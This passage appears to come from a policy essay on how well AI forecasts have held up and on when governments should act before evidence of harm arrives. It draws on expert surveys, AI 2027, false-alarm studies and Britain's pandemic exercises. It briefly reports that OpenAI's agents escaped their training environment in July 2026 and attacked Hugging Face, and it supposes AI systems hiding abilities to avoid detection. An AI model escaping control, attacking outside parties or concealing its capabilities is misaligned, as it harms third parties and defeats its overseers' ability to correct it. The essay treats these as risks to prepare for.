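The panel's next miss is harder to excuse. In April and May 2026, its members forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. They started from a figure of 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. If the figure doubled every four months from May, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

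In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. He had placed many forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one continued. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as comparable to one from 10 to 12 percent, although a score that doubles at the low end usually doubles again higher up.

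Forecasters did worst on new mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was less pessimistic, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. An AI system seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although Todd warns that full validation could take several years.

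People who already expected fast progress were better at forecasting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were slightly too high for one coding test and too low for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues used in their cybercrime models. They expected the best Cybench score to be 62 percent, and it was 82. Some had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

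In the survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later, so having the right general outlook is not enough reason to trust these forecasters.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of reality

Some forecasters have expected progress sooner than it came. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several examples, including Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, which doesn't measure how far off the date was. If the September 2026 result holds up, he was wrong by less than a year, while the researchers in the 2024 survey were wrong by almost three decades.

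The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems fully automate coding and then become superintelligent, all during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), the creators' own assessment, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a development that the scenario placed 10 months away would have taken about 15.

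AI 2027 made errors in both directions. It predicted that the best system would score 85 percent on a coding test by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 66 percent of the pace shown on the original graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was at 104 percent of the pace implied by the underlying model.

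It is also unclear how far AI 2027 was a forecast. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that they accepted a less likely story in exchange for more detail. A reader who treated 2027 as the group's settled prediction would have assumed more certainty than the group claimed.

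Metaculus forecasters also moved their median date for the first weakly general AI system later, from 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 to 17 October 2027 at the end of October (Anthony, 2020). This is weaker evidence of an error than it may seem, because in August they gave a quarter of their probability to dates before 9 January 2026. The median would therefore have moved later with each month that passed without such a system, even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology. The October date was also almost the same as the one they had given in February.

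Forecast dates for more advanced systems vary far more. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier when the survey was repeated a year later, and that rewording the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A plan that depends on one of these dates therefore has very little support.

The AI 2027 team has also had trouble with its later forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

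Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

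METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Naam argues almost the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than the METR trend and AI 2027 imply, and that the gap is widening. The two claims concern different companies and measures, so both could be right. AI might complete only short tasks on its own and still save a research team a lot of time. But the two claims would lead an official to quite different conclusions about how soon to act.

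### Harm that is too rare to score

Forecasts of AI test scores matter to a hospital only if they help predict danger. The survey that Epoch AI analysed comes closest to testing whether they do, because it included questions about whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models during 2025.

| Rating | Median forecast | Raised? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
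| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time would give. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and because OpenAI decided the answers, they had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. Their largest error came from doubting that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biologists made the same mistake in a separate study.

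A company's decision to raise a rating can be correct without anyone having been harmed, because a person who gets good advice from a model must still carry it out. A randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices, published in February 2026 with 153 participants, is evidence that a model's ability on tests does not translate directly into harm. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little reassurance about the much stronger models that followed.

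For catastrophes, there may never be enough cases to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent a year and another puts it at 1.5 percent. Each year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the first forecaster is right, by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Someone who began by finding them equally credible would favour the first by 20 to 1 after n quiet years, where:

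(0.997/0.985)ⁿ = 20

The answer is about 250 years. One catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by five to one, cancelling the evidence from about 133 years without one. Even if the first forecaster were right, at least one catastrophe in 250 years would be more likely than not.

The disagreement still matters for decisions. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3 percent adds up to about 3 percent, and one of 1.5 percent to about 14 percent. The expected-loss rule switches from waiting to the plan with triggers at about 13 percent. If the futures in the decision table cover ten years, the first forecaster should therefore wait and the second should choose the plan with triggers. A government could not collect evidence in time to show which of them is right.

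The usual scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1 percent, a forecaster who says so has an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who calls it impossible has an average of 0.0100. The Brier score is even worse than the logarithmic score at detecting that a forecaster never gives probabilities below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that detecting this with the Brier score would take around a trillion forecasts.

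The logarithmic score does penalize underestimates, since anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range. This is only partly a distortion. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5 percent, which is close to the top of her range but is also her honest overall probability.

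Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced good results when used to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies. It would work badly if most of the group shared a bias, because someone who noticed the bias could still score higher by predicting the others' biased forecasts.

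Where possible, pooling cases is a better way to gather evidence. If 25 hospital systems faced separate risks of a similar size, watching them all for ten years would provide as much evidence as watching one for 250 years. Governments can pool cases this way for ransomware but not for human extinction. Even for ransomware, a single attack on software that all the hospitals use would make their risks less separate.

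### Did anyone describe the 2026 break-ins in advance?

Forecasters cannot assign a probability to a form of harm until someone describes it, so most predictions about the form AI harm will take are stories. AI 2027, one such story, came fairly close to one part of what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their training environment and attacked Hugging Face. In its account of late 2025, AI 2027 said that training a fictional model to write code and browse the web on its own would "also make it a good hacker".

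The passage is right about the ability and plausibly about its source. It also fits the fact that the developer had not set out to build a weapon. But it does not describe agents attacking an outside company during training, and the danger it mentions next is AI helping terrorists design biological weapons. In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Futures Project graded the passage and judged that models were very good at helping human hackers but that it was unclear how good they were on their own.

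Other predictions about form have been less accurate. AI 2027 also predicted no incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted and threatened users without prompting. The AI Futures Project accepts that the "MechaHitler" episode may count against this prediction, although users had partly prompted it. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario for the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the later scenario, praises the 2021 one as almost entirely right. The 2021 scenario predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. It was also wrong about one harm, a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

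Scenarios are hard to score fairly. If a scenario has ten independent details and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 percent, so even a careful writer will probably get something wrong. After an event, people can search hundreds of old scenarios for the one that resembles it most and forget the others. A fairer test would be to ask writers in advance which details matter, publish all the scenarios, and have people who did not write them judge them later.

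A forecast that matched events imperfectly could still have been useful. A developer who read in AI 2027 that agents would become good hackers as a side effect of training had reason to treat its own training environment as a possible starting point for an attack. It could have tightened isolation and monitoring there without knowing whom the agents would attack. Hugging Face could not have learned from AI 2027 that it would be the victim, or when.

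### Decisions that the record can support

Officials can reasonably use forecasts of specific capabilities over the next year or so to decide how often to test models, where to set an alert and when safeguards must be ready. They should correct for the errors so far by treating an expert panel's median date as probably too late. In one May survey, a panel forecast the length of task that AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year, and systems reached that level before the survey closed. If a health ministry needs nine months to prepare its hospitals and a panel expects a dangerous hacking ability in twelve, the ministry would therefore be unwise to wait three months before starting.

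Until recently, a planner could have used a scenario like AI 2027 as the early limit and a panel's median as the late one. The November estimates put even the early limit in doubt. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks superhuman AI research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when progress takes longer. A ministry could avoid both faults by doing the cheap preparation now and renewing the expensive parts each year.

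The record gives much less support to a policy that depends on the exact probability of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown skill at estimating the chance of extinction, so a government should not ban open-weight models on the grounds that a panel's average estimate is 3 percent. An official also should not refuse a restriction on the grounds that superforecasters estimate 0.38 percent, since that number is equally untested and comes from the group that AI progress surprised most. She would need another argument, such as the cost of the restriction or how easily people could get round it.

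Officials also cannot use the forecasting record to choose protection against a particular form of attack. A scenario can suggest what to check, as AI 2027 might have done for a developer's training environment, but one partial success does not show that scenario writers will identify the next form of harm.

Sceptics should become more willing to use forecasts of harm if forecasters did well on many moderately common events. Suppose one panel gives each of many possible incidents a 10 percent chance, and a rival panel gives each 25 percent. One such incident might be a named region losing access to its hospital records within a year. If the rival panel is right, about 32 independent questions would on average provide enough evidence to favour it by 20 to 1, and a government could realistically commission that many each year. If neither panel did better than projecting last year's count forward,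 the sceptics would have a stronger case for spending the money on defences instead.

AI could make such forecasts easy to collect, but having more forecasters would not make predictions of catastrophes any easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The questions come from prediction markets and public databases, as Epoch AI explains, so they mostly concern kinds of events that people already track.

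Some disputes about capability will be settled sooner. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6 percent, using a definition precise enough to check. The 6 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.004 if Anthropic's prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. Either result should change how much weight officials give to developers' dates, but it would do very little to help them predict how many hospitals will be attacked.

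## What does waiting cost, and what does acting too early cost?

When forecasts of harm are this weak, an official may reasonably want to wait for better evidence. The evidence dilemma is that the harm may come before the evidence does, but acting early can also be a mistake. Whether waiting or acting early is the worse mistake depends on a few quantities that people can estimate or argue about separately.

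### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that keeping the choice open has value if people will learn more later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures the value of keeping a choice open as the extra benefit expected from waiting, compared with the best choice available today. In the earlier example of an open-weight model, releasing it at once was worth 30 units on average, and waiting a year for tests that were certain to reveal any danger was worth 72. Keeping the choice open was therefore worth 42 units.

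The OECD notes that there is no benefit to waiting if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right.

People on both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Supporters of restriction can say that a government should delay the release of an open-weight model until officials know more. Opponents can reply that restrictions are also hard to undo. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency controls on AI could permanently expand government power, because the next powerful technology will raise the same fears. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions but cannot reverse warming either.

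So the choice between acting and waiting depends on how much each side could lose and whether the answer will arrive in time to be useful, as well as on whether a step is irreversible.

### A test for waiting

Suppose a government can adopt a measure now, or wait until it knows whether a risk is real and adopt the measure only if it is. Five quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the risk is real;
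- q, the chance that a real risk causes harm before the government knows about it and can act;
- L, the loss if that happens;
- e, the share of the loss that early action would prevent;
- C, the cost of the measure.

If the risk is not real, the government saves C by waiting. If it is real, the government pays C sooner or later, so waiting saves nothing. But there is a chance q that the harm comes first, and the government then suffers a loss of e × L that it could have prevented. Waiting is therefore better only if:

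p × q × e × L < (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected harm from waiting and the right side is the expected saving. The table uses invented figures, with p at 0.1 and L at 100 throughout.

| Measure | q | e | C | Harm from waiting | Saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully effective | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Fully effective | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Act |
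| Narrow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Broad | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.35 | Act |
| Cheap | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.18 | Act |

Not knowing the form of a harm affects the result mainly through e. If a filter stops only the kind of attack its designers foresaw, and that kind accounts for 30 percent of the expected damage, e is 0.3 and the government should wait. It should still adopt a measure that works against most forms of attack, even if it costs more, or one that does a little good for very little money. Uncertainty about the form of an attack is therefore a good objection to a narrow, expensive measure but a weak one to backups.

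The test gives a similar ranking for the original decision table. With a 20 percent total chance of harm, divided between the two forms as before, the government should adopt the plan with triggers now if q is above about 50 percent, and general defences now if q is above about 78 percent. It should not restrict release yet, even if harm is certain to come before the truth is known, because restriction would waste too much in a harmless future (30 units).

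The test assumes that the measure is worth adopting if the risk is real, and that it works equally well if the government adopts it late, provided the harm has not yet happened. It also assumes that the government will learn whether the risk is real at the same time whether it acts or waits. In practice, a ban can slow learning, because nobody can observe how people use a model that has not been released.

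The government must also be able to drop a measure it no longer needs. Suppose the measure costs 1 unit if the government repeals it as soon as the fear proves unfounded, but 6 units if repeal takes another five years. With the slower repeal, the saving from waiting in the second row of the table rises from 0.9 to 5.4, and the government should wait. This is a good argument for early restrictions that expire unless legislators renew them.

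### Warnings that governments ignored

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two volumes of case studies published by the European Environment Agency in 2001 and 2013, is the best-known evidence on the harm done by waiting. Most of the cases concern hazards that governments did nothing about despite warnings. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences included hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland.

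These cases show that waiting can be disastrous, but not how often it is. The editors chose hazards that turned out to be real, so a reader of the first volume alone would conclude that every warning is correct. They looked for cases in which governments had acted on a false alarm, and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

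| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scientists still disagree or lack evidence | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 |
| The critics looked at only one of several dangers | 7 |
| The precaution created, or would have created, another risk | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner found that only four of 88 alleged false alarms were real false alarms, and they conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation, so the count supports only the weaker claim that these critics often pick bad examples. Measuring how often precaution is unnecessary would require taking a random sample of precautionary rules and checking what happened to each.

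The share of false alarms also depends on how we treat the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases where the risk was clearly real or clearly not, four were false alarms, or about 12 percent. If half of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless after governments had regulated them, the figure would be 20 out of 64, or 31 percent. Showing that something is safe is also much harder than showing that it is dangerous, so false alarms tend to stay in the undecided group.

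Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raises a further objection to the original count, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He argues that they called some risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. Some of their choices are hard to dispute, such as global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But even a perfect count would describe regulators who usually demand a lot of evidence before acting. Hansen and Tickner themselves give this as one reason false alarms are rare, and it means a more precautionary government could expect more of them.

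### The flu epidemic that never came

One of the four false alarms shows how hard it is to judge a decision by its outcome. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never arrived, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

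The programme cost roughly $225 million, including the lawsuits that followed, based on Hansen and Tickner's figures. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. The programme made financial sense if the chance of another pandemic was above about 6 percent, assuming that the pandemic would have cost as much as the 1957 one and come before anyone could be sure of it, and that the vaccine would have prevented half the loss. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

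But the government had an option between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this in its meeting. According to one account, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected it during a break, because people could die while the vaccine was on its way to them. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses reached people before massive outbreaks began. Stockpiling would therefore have made sense only if the government could distribute the vaccine quickly, and it could have worked on that in advance.

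### Encryption controls

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of restricting a technology too early is encryption. In the 1990s the American government feared that software for scrambling messages would help criminals hide from the police. According to their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the government limited exports of the software, proposed that products include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions. Encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

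Criminals do use encryption, so this wasn't a false alarm in Hansen and Tickner's sense, but the benefits of letting everyone have the software were much larger than the danger. A count of false alarms therefore misses this kind of mistake. The waiting test misses it too, because it assumes that the measure is worth adopting if the risk is real. Before using the test on a restriction, an official should ask whether she would still want the restriction if she knew that the danger existed.

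The government's withdrawal of the controls can support either side. It shows that a democracy can lift a restriction, but people lost some of the benefits of encryption in the meantime. Some restrictions end much sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 before users regained access. Losing a model for several weeks harms its users, but far less than a restriction that lasts for years.

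### The dispute over evidence-based policy

If waiting is worthwhile only when people learn something in time, it matters who produces the evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have made such demands for evidence before. When they faced regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, they promoted doubt about the science and said it was too early to act. They also point out that much of the evidence about AI comes from companies with an interest in the result. Lawyers commonly advise companies against describing a product's dangers in writing, since an opponent could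 use the documents in court. Companies may therefore have good reason not to produce the evidence a government is waiting for.

Before an unprecedented failure, there is little evidence that it will happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights about 39 percent of the time, so Challenger's successes were weak evidence that it was safe.

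The history of tobacco is a slightly unfair comparison, because we now know that the people asking for more evidence were wrong. More attention to evidence might have helped in the swine flu case, where the programme went ahead even though a British study and an American one both suggested that the virus was mild.

*Pitfalls* distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules, such as a requirement to register a model or report incidents, limit how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting.

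In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group that included Narayanan published a more detailed proposal in *Science*. They too warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to prevent regulation, and they say policymakers should not remain idle while the evidence is thin. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

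The two groups now mostly agree on what to do first, but they differ on some details. Casper and colleagues would use computing power to decide which developers must register or report, since the worst result of a bad threshold would be some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on computing power absolutely. Casper and colleagues would also require developers to have outsiders assess their models, whereas the *Science* group speaks of incentives.

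Critics of process rules worry that these rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary. That seems mostly right, although an agency that already has a register of models could also restrict those models for bad reasons.

Neither group settles when a government should impose a costly restriction if the evidence will probably come too late. Process rules make that situation less common but cannot eliminate it.

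### Measures that buy time

Reporting rules and response plans make waiting safer by shortening the time before a government can act. In the earlier example, the fully effective measure costs 1 unit. Suppose a government would normally need 18 months to learn that a risk is real and six more to respond, with a 20 percent chance of harm within those two years. Incident reporting cuts the first period to three months, and a prepared plan cuts the second to one month. If harm from a real risk is equally likely at any time, the results are as follows.

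| Preparation (invented figures) | Months until the government can act | q | Expected harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Response plan only | 19 | 16% | 1.6 |
| Incident reporting only | 9 | 8% | 0.8 |
| Both | 4 | 4% | 0.4 |

The saving from waiting is still 0.9, so reporting alone makes waiting the better choice. Adding the plan halves the remaining danger. Reporting and the plan together would be worth buying if they cost no more than about half as much as the measure itself.

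But somebody has to decide what counts as an incident. The *Science* paper notes that there are no precise standards for who must report, what they must report or to whom. It suggests learning from cybersecurity, where a US agency already runs a database of attacks on critical infrastructure.

Response plans have a similar problem, because several organisations have to act at once. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry's staff could then notice, for example, that a hospital and a power company both count on the same repair crew. A company might also have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when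 its trigger was reached.

Mengesha expects resistance, since companies like to keep their options open in a crisis and everyone benefits from a plan that only some pay for. Badly set triggers can also raise too many false alarms, which makes people stop trusting the system and press for looser standards, or miss real problems, which lets harm build up unnoticed.

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

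Some employees of the leading AI companies want governments to prepare a much larger option, and on 28 July 2026 they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

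Their reasoning is close to Arrow and Fisher's. They think AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and they say society "may need the option to buy time". No company can create this option alone, because slowing down would put it behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

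OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count he cites, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signers included several chief scientists, so the letter is good evidence that some senior researchers are worried, but weaker evidence of what most employees think.

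Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous, thinks the letter is too mild. He says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He believes p and L are so large that waiting for more evidence makes no sense. Other critics fear that any international system for slowing AI would lead to tyranny. That fear also deserves an answer, because a government could misuse the power to slow AI, and officials can be wrong about which technologies to restrict, as they were with the encryption controls.

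The tools the signers want would probably take years to build, since countries would need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down. A government that waited until it was sure it needed them would be unprepared, like the flu officials who had a stockpile but no way to deliver it. Research on verification also restricts nobody, so it is easier to justify now than a slowdown. Legislators could reduce the danger that these tools are misused by deciding in advance who may order a slowdown and how long it can last without a vote.

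### Does the warning usually come in time?

People who would act early and people who would wait often disagree most about q. Those who expect small failures to reveal a danger before a large one happens think q is low. Others think an AI system could hide its abilities, or that the first serious attack could come without smaller ones before it.

Researchers could collect evidence on this by checking, for each AI risk that proved to be real, whether a government had enough warning to act before serious harm occurred. Suppose one side thinks that q is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. About 18 cases in a row with enough warning would favour the first side by 20 to 1. Each case without enough warning would favour the second side by 4 to 1, which would cancel about eight cases with enough warning.

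The researchers would have to list the risks before they knew the outcomes, or they would repeat the selection problem in *Late Lessons*. They would also have to decide how broadly to describe each risk. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, governments got an early warning that AI systems can escape from their developers, but Hugging Face had already been harmed. A good record on ransomware would be weak evidence about an AI system that was deliberately avoiding detection, so people who worry mainly about loss of control could accept all of this evidence and still refuse to wait.

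## Do foresight exercises improve decisions?

An early warning helps only if officials know what to do with it, and governments run foresight exercises partly to teach them this. Britain's pandemic planning before 2020 is the closest thing to a real test of these exercises. Officials knew that another pandemic would probably come, but not which germ would cause it.

### What Britain planned for

Hallett (2024), who chairs Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concludes in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country was "ill prepared" and had planned for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared in the world.

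British officials described each national risk with a "reasonable worst case scenario", a severe but plausible example of it. In 2019, they had only two such scenarios for infectious disease.

| Scenario | Deaths | Other people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| New infectious disease other than influenza | 200 | 2,000 |

The figures for a new disease came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. An expert committee had warned that nobody could estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger, but the Department of Health used SARS as its only model. The plans therefore covered a small coronavirus outbreak and a huge influenza pandemic, but not a coronavirus pandemic.

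Officials also left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because they found their effects hard to predict. In the scenario for a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. So nobody worked out what it would take to trace contacts during a pandemic.

### Two exercises in 2016

Britain rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak. The Department of Health commissioned a one-day exercise after the Chief Medical Officer raised concerns about MERS, a deadly relative of SARS, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016). The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people.

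They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Hallett found that the department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but never produced the briefing or planned for quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population. They concluded that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 had still not been fully carried out. The exercise also began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the disease early.

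In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed that planners should use more varied scenarios and consider more radical ways to control transmission. The officials who drew up the resulting programme left out both points. The committee never met again, and the programme's board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Hallett thinks the work would have missed its deadline in any case.

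Most people outside central government did not know what the exercises had found, so they could not press for action. The BMJ's *Exercise Alice* (2021) reports that the former health secretary, Matt Hancock, told MPs that all the plans had been for influenza. His old department admitted only with great reluctance that it had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. The head of the local councils' association told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed councils' planning.

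### Why the Inquiry rejected a single worst case

Hallett recommends that governments stop relying on one worst case for each risk. Her main reason is that planners had treated influenza as representative of all pandemics. Diseases spread by different routes, so they call for different equipment and skills. She also agrees with the warning in a 2010 review that people could mistake a single scenario for a prediction.

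Katharine Hammond, who ran the government unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything. She preferred to build capabilities that officials could adapt quickly, and said her unit did not have the staff for many pandemic scenarios. Her objection is reasonable, because the government could not finish the work from the exercises it had already run. But adding a third scenario would have taken far less work than planning for everything, and Hallett argues that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

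Hallett also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events can do enormous damage. Planners still need some minimum likelihood, or their list of risks would be endless. In 2019 they left out risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next year or two. A coronavirus pandemic would surely have passed that test, since two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared since 2002. Its absence from the list is better evidence that planners missed a risk than that they gave too much weight to likelihood.

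Hallett judged the plans knowing which disease had come. An inquiry after an influenza pandemic might have praised the same focus on influenza, though it would still have found the unfinished work.

### Imagination or follow-through?

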